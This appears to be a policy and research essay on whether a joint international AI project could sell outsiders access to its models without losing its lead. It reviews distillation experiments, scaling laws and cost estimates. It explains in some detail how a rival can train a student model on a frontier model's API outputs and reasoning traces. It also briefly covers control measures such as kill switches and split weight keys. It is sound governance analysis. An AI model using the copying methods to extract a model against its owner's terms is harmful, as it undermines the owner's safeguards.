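# Sharing access to a joint AI project's models without giving away its lead

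## What a joint AI project would offer to countries outside it

In a joint AI project, several governments develop AI together and agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. Researchers have published designs for such projects, and for looser arrangements with similar aims, since at least 2023. Most of the designs include benefit sharing, in which members give outsiders part of what AI yields, as money, products, access to models, chips or know-how. The motive is partly moral and partly practical, because countries will want something in return for not building their own most advanced AI, and those that get nothing have more reason to race the project or steal from it.

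Access to the models is the awkward item on that list. Anyone who can query a model can save its answers and train another model on them. If this method works well, access promised to outsiders to keep them from competing would instead help them compete. How well the method works, how far behind the project its users stay, and how long a lead the project needs are separate questions that require different kinds of evidence.

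### Models, access and copying

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at a given date. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model gives useful answers. Developers measure the amount of calculation this takes, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

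Anyone who has a model's weights can run and modify the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests over a network and get answers back. The owner can then record requests, refuse some of them and cut a customer off, none of which is possible once the customer has a copy of the weights.

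API access therefore does not give customers the model itself, but every answer reveals a little about how the model behaves. Distillation exploits this by training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

Suppose a company outside the project has a weak model that solves one in five algebra word problems. Its staff write 10,000 problems, send them to a frontier model through the API and save the worked solutions. They then train their own model, the student, to predict the solutions of the frontier model, the teacher, word by word. Wherever the student gives a low probability to the teacher's next word, training adjusts the student's weights slightly to raise that probability. After enough rounds, the student writes solutions in the teacher's manner, even for new problems, and might solve three in five. The company has improved its model without seeing the teacher's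 weights or working out how the developer made the teacher good at algebra.

The answers would cost very little. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), puts the price of one leading model in early 2025 at about $18 for a million tokens (words or fragments of words) of input and a million of output. If each problem and each solution ran to 500 tokens, the whole set would cost about $90. The buyer may also get the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many models write before the answer. If the owner shows this trace to customers, a student model can learn from the working as well as the result.

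### The draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out an unusually concrete design, including a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The note defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international project that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) makes clear that the plan is a work in progress, and the note's author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Even so, the plan is detailed enough to examine whether a promise of access would undo the rest of the bargain.

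The plan has nine founding members. Five are the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is also important in chip-making, but it is not a founder because Forethought wants to improve the chance that China will take part. Taiwan, China, other countries and large companies could join later by buying equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Later joiners could buy another 23%, and the remaining 10% would go to countries in good standing.

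Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies get none. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself with 52% of the votes. Major decisions need two-thirds, so the United States could block them but could not pass them alone. They include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether a non-member is in good standing. A non-member's access and standing would therefore depend on the consent of the United States and some other members.

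In the note's summary, members agree to ban all frontier training runs outside the project, but the treaty text allows exceptions. A member may still train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves and overseers can verify that the model is not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research and development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes its own US-led allied project, puts the training compute for Meta's Llama 3 at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold is about 25 times that. The project could change the threshold as methods improve. (Whether a limit on training compute would catch a model built by distillation is a separate question.) The aim is specifically to keep AI's ability to build better AI under the project's control.

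A non-member in good standing is a country outside the project that keeps its conditions and receives benefits in return. The conditions are short. The country must verifiably not have tried to train a model above the threshold without permission, and it must not have launched cyber attacks or other aggressive action against members. What it gets appears twice in the note, and the two versions differ a little:

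- **Model access.** The summary promises "cheap restricted API access". The treaty promises the ability to buy API access to those models that the project has chosen to open.
- **Money.** The summary promises a share of equity and the treaty a fraction of the profits. The project would divide half of the 10% equally among countries and the other half by population.
- **Trade.** Both versions let the country trade in AI products. The summary covers AI-related and AI-generated goods, the treaty new products developed by AI.
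- **Pledges.** Both include commitments not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. The treaty adds a fair share of newly valuable resources.

The treaty text doesn't require a low price for access, and it lets the project decide which models outsiders may use and when. The project could use its newest model internally for a year, give outsiders access to last year's model in the meantime, and still comply with the treaty. The release delay is the time the project uses a model internally before outsiders may use it, and the treaty sets no minimum or maximum for it.

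A typical country's share of the 10% equity would be small. If 100 countries qualified, the half split equally would give each of them 0.05% of the project. A country with a tenth of the qualifying population would get another 0.5% from the half split by population. These shares could still be worth a lot if the project came to dominate the world economy. That possibility also explains why a treaty about AI contains pledges on sovereignty. Forethought argues elsewhere in the series that, after a large enough burst of AI progress, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

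Countries that are not in good standing would get none of this, and the members would cut them out of all AI-related trade. Forethought would also like chip-supplying countries outside the project to promise not to sell to them, and names China and Russia as possible targets. Only members would have the right to buy frontier chips, so even an outside country in good standing could get answers from the project's models but would lack the best hardware for training its own.

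### What the lead is for

Forethought ranks at least a short-term monopoly on AGI development as the most important requirement after political feasibility. The main reason is that a developer with no close rival could slow down during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities grow far faster than before. Forethought takes this possibility seriously and thinks that even pauses of a few months each might be worth a great deal.

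The monopoly would also give the project power over how AI is used. It could bring forward uses with less economic or military value and ban some dangerous ones. The project could also secure the weights more easily. Forethought proposes encrypting them, if that proves technically feasible, and giving each founding member a part, so that nobody could assemble the whole unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

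A country that benefits from the arrangement has less reason to steal model weights, spy on the project, cut corners on safety to catch up, or resort to brinkmanship. Forethought adds that sharing the benefits is fairer and would improve people's lives.

To pull clear of the competition, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought estimates that, on current trends, the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and acknowledges that governments might find it hard to put even that much into a single project, let alone $10 trillion. A follower who can learn from the leader's outputs may avoid part of what the leader spends on discovery. The $90 worth of algebra answers shows why this is a concern, although a handful of algebra problems is not comparable to a frontier model.

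These purposes do not all need the same lead. A three-month pause is safe if the nearest rival needs six months to catch up, but risky if it needs only two. A ban on a dangerous use is easier to undermine, because it stops working once any follower offers the same ability without the ban, and a follower may reach that one ability long before it matches the leader overall. Protecting the weights hardly depends on the lead. Neither does preventing any single country from controlling superintelligence, another of Forethought's main aims. That depends on the votes, the split encryption keys and the kill switches that the leaders of all founding members could use on the data centres.

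The draft treaty defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyber attack, and that nobody can realistically alter to make it unsafe. This definition doesn't rule out a customer buying the model's answers and training a different model on them, since that neither steals nor alters the project's model.

### What other proposals offer

The idea of using access as an inducement predates Forethought's note. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) outlined a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it. Its primary purpose would be to serve societies that commercial developers neglect. More speculatively, they suggested that it could offer membership and access to its safe technology to countries that accept a set of rules, such as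 stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would leave development mostly to private companies. Member states would commit to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together keep non-members from undercutting either commitment, mainly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. The benefits would compensate countries for the burden of the rules. Recipients would choose from a menu that could include subsidised access to deployed frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local experts, and cash. O'Keefe writes that recipient countries should be "in the driver's seat" in saying what they would find attractive, partly because China may offer technological aid with fewer strings.

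In a GovAI report surveying the options, Dennis and colleagues sort what a leading state could share into three categories: resources for developing AI (computing power, data, talent, knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and money. The choice among these matters because, as they describe, sharing can affect how hard states race. It can calm a race because a state that expects a decent portion of the gains loses less by not winning. But it can also intensify one if the shared technology narrows the gap, because a lagging state then has a better chance of winning, and a state that would have stayed out may decide to compete.

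A lagging state compares what it would get by staying out of the race with the prize for winning times its chance of winning, minus the cost of racing. A payment that stops when the state starts racing raises only the value of staying out. Shared technology raises that value too, but it also raises the state's chance of winning, and the state keeps what it has learned after it breaks the agreement. Which effect is larger depends on how much the state learns from the technology.

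O'Keefe warned that a badly designed scheme could let a recipient defect and keep the shared computing power and model weights. Benefit sharing would therefore have to empower recipients and still survive their defection. Ho and colleagues had already noted that it may be difficult to protect widely deployed models from imitation, and that participants in a shared safety project might use a model's outputs to clone it. They proposed restricting who may take part and making acceptance of the rules a condition of membership. Dennis and colleagues favour "structured access", in which developers let outsiders use a model through an API that limits how far they can change its behaviour and helps to enforce rules on use. This addresses O'Keefe's worry about weights better than the worry about imitation.

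By late 2025, the definition of benefit-sharing had come to include restraint as well as access. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, bases its proposal on three aims: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building capacity, and preventing the proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Including all three in one framework does not show that they are compatible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still lists as an open question how the world can get the benefits of widespread access without the risks of proliferation. It gives API access with light-touch monitoring for misuse as an example of a possible answer.

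### Which benefits could teach a rival

The proposed benefits differ greatly in what a rival developer could learn from them and in whether the giver can take them back.

| Benefit | What it gives a rival developer | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Nothing about the model, though it can pay for staff and chips | Future payments only |
| Products made with AI | Whatever the finished product reveals | Future sales only |
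| API access | The model's answers, in whatever number the buyer can collect | Access yes, saved answers no |
| Weights | The whole model, ready to run and modify | No |
| Chips | No knowledge, but the means to train and run models | Hardly, unless the giver keeps them and rents out their use |

Money is the safest benefit to offer countries outside the project. It still carries some risk because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, recipients can spend it on anything, including AI resources. But a country can only buy frontier chips if somebody will sell them, and Forethought's treaty reserves those chips for members.

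Products are nearly as safe when the AI's work is finished before the sale. Buyers of a drug that an AI designed can learn the drug's molecule but very little about the model. If the product contains a running model, as a tutoring service or a coding assistant does, someone who wants training data could question it just as they would an API. A project that offered "products, not models" would have to decide whether such services count as products or models.

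API access is partly reversible. The owner can end it at any moment, which is largely enough to stop misuse, but can't take back answers that a customer has already stored.

Weights and chips are the most generous things a joint project could share, but the proposals mostly reserve them for participating countries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the allied project could either serve users in those countries from a central API or transfer the weights to licensed companies and agencies there, which would adapt the model and sell access themselves. The paper compares this transfer to a central plant enriching uranium and shipping it to power stations under inspection. Someone would also have to monitor the licence holders in case they passed on copies or retrained the model for dangerous purposes. The project would get the newest chips first, and its licensed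 partners would get them second-hand once it moved to the next generation. Only one footnote discusses what countries outside the alliance might receive, and it ends by calling for more research on what the Global South could bargain with.

Although weights and chips are ranked together, sharing weights hands over what the leader has already achieved, while sharing chips lets the recipient make advances of its own. Chips also make the other benefits more valuable to a rival, because a developer can't do much with saved model answers if it has no chips to train on. Dennis and colleagues make the broader point that any one AI resource is worth little without the others. So there is a rationale for the treaty to offer API access without frontier chips, and the protection this gives depends on how much compute it takes to train a student model on the saved answers.

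### The argument that sharing access defeats the project

The case against sharing access has five steps, and all of them must hold. Most are matters of degree, so the argument may work for one project or type of access but not for another.

1. **Outsiders need an inducement.** A country that could build frontier models, or hopes to, gives up wealth and security by stopping. It may demand payment for that, or the threat of exclusion from AI trade may be enough. Past bargains over strategic technology bear on this, above all those in which leading states shared satellites and nuclear technology in return for restraint. So does the value of what outsiders can get for nothing. Dennis and colleagues observed in early 2025 that most of the world could freely download models near the frontier, and an inducement has to beat that. A treaty that stopped outside frontier training would presumably make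 the free models fall further behind, and the project's own models more attractive.

2. **The inducement must include access to models.** Money, products and pledges might do instead. The evidence here is what outsiders ask for today and what they have settled for in the past. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, urged Canada and the European Union to demand visibility into the most capable models, which companies often do not release. Visibility is less than use, and test results might satisfy a government that mainly wants to know what is coming. Promises of cash have a credibility problem, on the other hand. Dennis and colleagues recall that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. A working model is a benefit that a country can check every day.

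3. **Access yields outputs that a rival can learn from.** Some outputs are unavoidable, since a model that returned no answers would be of no use to anyone. But the project decides how many answers each customer may collect, whether to show reasoning traces, how old the available model is and whether it is a general model or a narrow one. It can also look for customers whose requests resemble the building of a training set. Tests of such safeguards, and of ways around them, are the relevant evidence.

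4. **Those outputs let a rival follow within months.** The time between a leading model reaching a capability level and a follower reaching it is the lag, and a developer that does not lead but reproduces the leader's capabilities soon afterwards is a fast follower. Evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train students on a teacher's outputs and measure the gain, from reports by American companies and agencies that foreign developers have harvested answers on a large scale, and from measurements of the lag itself. The comparison that matters for the project is with a world in which outsiders have no access. Followers also do their own research, hire experienced staff and read published papers. If they would trail by eight months without access and by seven with it, the promise costs the project one month.

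5. **A lead of months defeats the purpose.** This depends on how fast AI improves while the project holds its lead, and on what the project has to get done in that time. Estimates of how far AI could speed up its own research bear on it, as do estimates of how long safety work takes and how quickly an advantage in AI turns into a military or economic one. Forethought's remark that pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable suggests that even a short lead is worth having. Some planners would do without one. In Larsen, Dean and colleagues' *AI 2040*, a scenario with policy recommendations attached, governments make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The scenario delays superintelligence until 2040 all the same. Its restraint rests partly on "mutually assured compute destruction", in other words on each side's ability to destroy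 the other's computing power, so no one needs to stay ahead in order to slow down.

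## Experiments on how much a model learns from another model's outputs

How closely outsiders could follow the project through an API depends first on how much a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Researchers have measured this repeatedly since 2023, nearly always with students much smaller than a frontier model. Some students gained nothing or got worse, while others came close to their teachers on hard mathematics. Much of the difference comes from whether the student saw the teacher's reasoning and how broad a skill the researchers tested.

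### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. After the words "the opposite of hot is", a teacher might give "cold" a probability of 90%, "cool" 4%, and thousands of other tokens tiny shares of the rest. In distillation as researchers first defined it, the student learns to reproduce this whole distribution. At every token, training tries to make the following number, the loss, as small as possible:

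Loss = −τ² Σₐ pₜ(a) log pₛ(a)

Here pₜ(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, pₛ(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature τ divides the logits before they become probabilities, so a higher τ makes the distribution more even. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that τ = 1 gives the best students, and at that value the temperature drops out of the formula. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

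Most APIs return text without the full distribution. The student then has to treat the teacher's token as the correct one, and the loss at that token is −log pₛ(token). Developers train on any text this way, and the company with the 10,000 algebra problems trained its student the same way. If the teacher wrote "cold", the student learns nothing about "cool" from that answer. It could still learn the teacher's 4% probability for "cool" from many answers in which the word occasionally appears, but that takes far more data. The word "distillation" now covers both methods.

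*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) gives two reasons why distillation for reasoning is mostly done by training on text. Owners of closed models often do not release the logits. Different model families also split text into tokens differently, so one model's probabilities do not correspond to another's.

In on-policy distillation, a newer variant, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token. This corrects the student's own mistakes, which might never appear in the teacher's writing. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) compares this method with more training on text, for a student that had already trained on text from a teacher in another model family. On-policy distillation brought the student to 44.4% on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, with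 20,000 further examples. Ordinary training would have needed about 482,000 examples to reach that score, and on-policy distillation took about 4% of the compute. The 482,000 figure is extrapolated from a trend. Even so, an API that returned the teacher's probabilities for any text a customer submitted would be a much better tool for copying than one that returned only answers.

### Where a rival's outputs enter training

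Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Midtraining continues with a smaller, better selection of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates good answers to a large set of prompts. Finally, in reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

Another model's outputs can help at nearly all of these stages. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes several uses. Its author, Nathan Lambert, helped build the open model Olmo 3. The obvious use is to have the teacher write training examples, known as synthetic data. Developers also have a strong model clean up data they already own, which can use many tokens to produce a few good ones. They also have it grade their own model's answers against a list of criteria.

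Reasoning traces matter most in midtraining and SFT, and several companies now hide them from customers or show only summaries. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says a typical SFT set has around a million prompts and argues that the answers would be very hard to train on without the traces. He adds that finding good prompts is often harder than getting the answers.

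RL is different because the model has to learn from its own attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had its reasoning model R1 make 16 attempts at each problem during RL and compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. When all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a type of problem once in 1,000 tries has less than a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If it succeeds once in 20 tries, the chance is 56%. A modest amount of copied reasoning can therefore make a problem learnable even if the student still fails at it most of the time.

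This use of a rival's outputs is known as a cold start. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data now serves mostly this purpose, and that the big jumps in ability come from RL afterwards. The post acknowledges that Zyphra itself prefers distilling from models to paying human experts, because it is vastly cheaper for much the same quality. A follower without access could hire experts instead, so on this view cutting off access would raise its costs without stopping its progress.

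Much of the distillation in current models doesn't involve a rival. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how leading developers train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then merge them into one model by on-policy distillation. The teachers are usually the developer's own models and no larger than the student.

### What the scaling law predicts

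Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters (another word for weights), on up to 512 billion tokens. They used the results to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources that go into it. They measure performance by cross-entropy, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the tokens that really come next in a text. In slightly simplified notation, the law is

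Lₛ = Lₜ + m · (A/Nₛᵅ + B/Dₛᵝ)ᵞ

where Lₛ and Lₜ are the cross-entropies of student and teacher, Nₛ is the number of parameters in the student, and Dₛ is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants that the researchers fitted to the data. In words, the student's error is the teacher's error plus a shortfall, and the shortfall shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains for longer. The multiplier m is

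m = Lₜ^(−c₀) · [1 + (Lₜ/(d·L₀))^(1/k)]^(−c₁k)

where c₀, c₁, d and k are also fitted constants, and L₀ is the cross-entropy the student would have reached by training on ordinary text without a teacher. A better teacher has a lower Lₜ, which lowers the first term of the law but raises m. The formula predicts the students' actual cross-entropy to within about 1%.

To see when distillation saves compute, Busbridge and colleagues add up the compute used to train the student, run the teacher to produce its probabilities, and train the teacher. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and running a model takes 2. Suppose a student with 10 billion parameters learns from a trillion tokens, and its teacher has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, and running the teacher takes 2 × 10²³. Training the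 teacher took 6 × 10²⁴, or 100 times as much as training the student.

According to the law, a developer that has to pay for all three and wants only one student should train the student directly. Distillation is better only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. An API customer is in that position because the project has already paid for the teacher and charges for its answers.

With enough compute or data, ordinary training always catches up with distillation, because a student that has seen enough text can predict it just as well without a teacher. Larger students reach this point later. In their conference slides, Busbridge and colleagues put the largest saving from distillation at about threefold. Under this law, a follower that could nearly afford its own frontier training run would gain proportionally less from a teacher than one with a small budget.

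Applied to an API, the law would tend to overstate how much a follower learns, because the students in the experiments learned from full probability distributions, which teach more per token than text does. It would also tend to understate the learning, because the teachers and students all trained on the same public collection of web text, so the teachers had no private knowledge to pass on. A frontier model's answers also reflect expert-written data and RL that a follower may lack, and a law about predicting web text doesn't measure their value.

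Newer pretraining experiments show similar or smaller gains. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with each of 24 teachers and compared it with the same student trained on the same data without a teacher. The most helpful teachers raised average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by a relative 4.3%, or less than two percentage points from a baseline of about 40%. The strongest teacher raised it by only 2.8%. Even a teacher that was smaller than the student and trained on less data raised it by 1.3%.

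*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports a larger saving. Its small models, of up to 4 billion parameters, cost between a half and a tenth as much to pretrain as other teams' models of similar size. Those teams used different data and methods, however, so the teacher model may not account for all of the saving.

### When a teacher is too good for its student

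Because m rises as the teacher improves, the law implies that past some point a better teacher can produce a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues observed it in their experiments. As the teacher improved, the student's probabilities moved further from the teacher's, until the student could no longer benefit from the improvement. They attribute the gap to a difference in the two models' capacity to learn, and a difference in size is only one example of this.

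A strong capacity gap would help a joint project keep its lead, because weak followers would find it hard to learn from its best model. Kajitsuka and colleagues tested how much the gap matters in practice, using teachers' written reasoning rather than their probabilities. They first repeated an earlier experiment on mathematics and added a comparison with the students' scores before distillation, which the earlier experiment had left out. In most cases, distillation had made the students worse. A plausible explanation is that the students were already good at mathematics and imitating the teacher overwrote some of what they knew.

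They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average, and trained each student on everything its teacher had solved correctly. When the teachers had 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, distillation consistently helped on 11 of the tasks, and eight of these showed signs of a capacity gap. When the teachers were the same size but one wrote much longer reasoning, distillation helped on ten tasks, and only two showed such signs. Where one teacher was much better than the other at a task on which distillation worked, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's, so a project could not count on its model being too advanced to copy.

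### From copied style to copied skill

Early attempts to copy a model through its API looked more successful than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet the models did no better than before this training on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, and more imitation data did not help. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers like ChatGPT's, but the answers were often wrong.

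Narrow imitation worked much better even then. Gudibande and colleagues trained a student model on about 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs in the style of one factual benchmark, and it quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that benchmark. They also found that using a larger base model (the model before fine-tuning) helped far more than adding imitation data. They concluded that broad imitation would take an enormous and varied dataset, and that developers of open models should improve their base models instead.

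By January 2025 there were better base models, and teacher models that wrote out long reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open-weight models on 800,000 examples made with R1. It used only SFT on text, so a customer who could see R1's reasoning could have done the same. The table shows the students built on Alibaba's Qwen models and a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by RL alone. MATH is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult graduate-level science questions.

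| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| 32-billion model, RL alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o, then a well-known commercial model, on AIME by 28.9% to 9.3%, but lost by 33.8% to 49.9% on GPQA, which needs more knowledge of science. A student with 7 billion parameters did nearly as well as R1 on MATH but much worse on AIME and GPQA, so MATH alone understates the gap between them. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

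The last row of the table is the most informative about the value of copying, because both 32-billion models came from the same family. DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of RL on one of them and still ended up 25.6 points behind the distilled model on AIME. But RL did far better with a larger base model. Starting from DeepSeek's own 671-billion-parameter model, without any SFT on reasoning traces, RL alone raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost the same as the finished R1. Copied reasoning was worth a great deal to a developer with a small model and rather little to one with a large model and the compute for RL. (Any base model that has read the recent web will also have read some AI-written text, so "without a teacher" is never quite true.)

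In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) worked out what makes a good training set of reasoning copied from another model. They ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, changing one step of the process at a time. Each experiment in the main series fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples. They then scaled up the best recipe to 1.2 million examples. The resulting model scored 53% on AIME 2025, compared with 8% for the model they started from and 38% for DeepSeek's student of the same size. It scored 54% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 33% for DeepSeek's student. DeepSeek had measured that student at 49%, so scores are comparable only within one team's tests.

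Several of their findings would make copying easier. Asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question worked about as well as asking more questions. Throwing out answers that looked wrong did not help enough to justify the loss of data, so a copier does not need to check them. The choice of questions mattered much more, and taking them from one or two good sources worked better than mixing 16.

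The best teacher was QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Its students scored about two points higher on average than R1's, although R1 itself scored 8 points higher than QwQ-32B on GPQA and 23 points higher on another science test. Lambert reports that later open projects have also struggled to make the strongest models work as teachers. This weakens the case for delaying releases as a protection, because an older model might teach outsiders nearly as well as the newest one, except in areas where the newest is far ahead.

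*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, describes a complete training process that includes copied reasoning. The team published the data and code along with the model. The model trains on synthetic reasoning traces in midtraining and again in SFT, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with RL. The 32-billion-parameter version narrows the gap to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. An extended version roughly ties with Qwen 3 on AIME 2024 but trails it on GPQA, 57.5% to 67.3%. It is unclear how much of the reduction in training tokens comes from copied reasoning, since the team also put a lot of work into selecting its other data.

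In a controlled experiment, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026, *The Distillation Game*) trained a 3-billion-parameter student on summaries of reasoning from three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The student's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from about 1–3% to 52–55%. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose only from 11% to 12–16%. A model that can solve 11% of competition problems should solve more than 3% of grade-school ones, so part of the GSM8K gain probably comes from learning to give answers in the expected form. The MATH gain is a better guide to how much new mathematics the student learned.

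### How much compute copying saves

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tries to use such results to estimate whether real companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. Several Chinese companies are in this position. For example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Any technique that helps both sides equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged, so only advantages that favour the developers with less compute help them keep up.

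Epoch AI considers three such advantages and finds distillation the most convincing. Poorer companies do not seem to invent new methods faster than rich ones, and both can copy each other's published ideas. Epoch AI estimates that distillation could bring a follower very close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

It reaches this estimate by setting a few rough comparisons side by side:

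- **DeepSeek's students.** To match their MATH scores without a teacher, a developer would need orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. For GPQA the difference is only several-fold.
- **Olmo 3.** Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving in tokens as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.
- **OpenAI's "mini" models.** These probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and in blind comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

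The comparisons measure different things (compute, tokens and parameters), and Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. Epoch AI wrongly describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size. Ettinger and colleagues say only that it narrows the gap, so the sixfold figure overstates the saving at equal quality. Epoch AI is also wrong that DeepSeek's student models learned from R1's full probability distributions. They learned from text, which makes the result more relevant to API access, since ordinary customers get text too.

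If the estimate is right, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had 30% with a threefold saving, or 60% with a sixfold saving. That is a large improvement, but the follower would still be behind, and a leader that kept increasing its own compute would extend its lead.

Epoch AI's caveats mostly lower the estimate for broad ability. A student that does well on a few benchmarks may do worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require recalling many facts. Small students lose more, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. The leaders can also keep their best models to themselves. But Epoch AI thinks the saving could be much larger than several-fold for narrow skills, which would make a ban on a single dangerous use especially hard to maintain.

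The amount of text involved is small. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens, which would cost at most $72,000 at the early 2025 price that Dennis and colleagues give. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Lambert thinks such amounts could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but he doubts they explain much of how closely Chinese developers follow.

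Buying a model's answers can also replace compute that a developer doesn't have. Lambert recalls that the Olmo team used millions of GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on borrowed machines to generate synthetic data. Training the 32-billion-parameter model itself took about 1.4 million GPU-hours on different hardware. A developer that can't buy enough chips can get the same help by paying for API access to a model running on someone else's. This is a weak point in Forethought's plan to deny outsiders frontier chips while selling them answers.

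### What a follower still has to train, and how long it takes

A follower that trains on copied answers still has to do most of the work itself. It needs a good base model, and to reason across many kinds of task it needs RL at scale, including thousands of practice tasks with reliable ways to check the results. The Zyphra researcher thinks those tasks and checks are the real bottleneck. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as RL accounts for more of a model's final performance. Both have worked on models that use distilled data, so they know the process well, but they may also have an interest in playing down concerns about it. *DeepSeek-R1* also suggests that distillation may have limits, and that advances beyond human ability may still require stronger base models and more RL.

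Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If copying the leaders removed the need for research, we would expect them to use less on experiments than on final runs.

Training also takes time, however much a follower knows. Epoch AI estimates that a developer that understood every new method on the day a rival released its model would still need about three months to train its own, during which the leader would move on. This is a useful minimum for a follower that starts from scratch. Olmo 3 took less time to train, 56 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, but it is a small model and the figure excludes earlier research.

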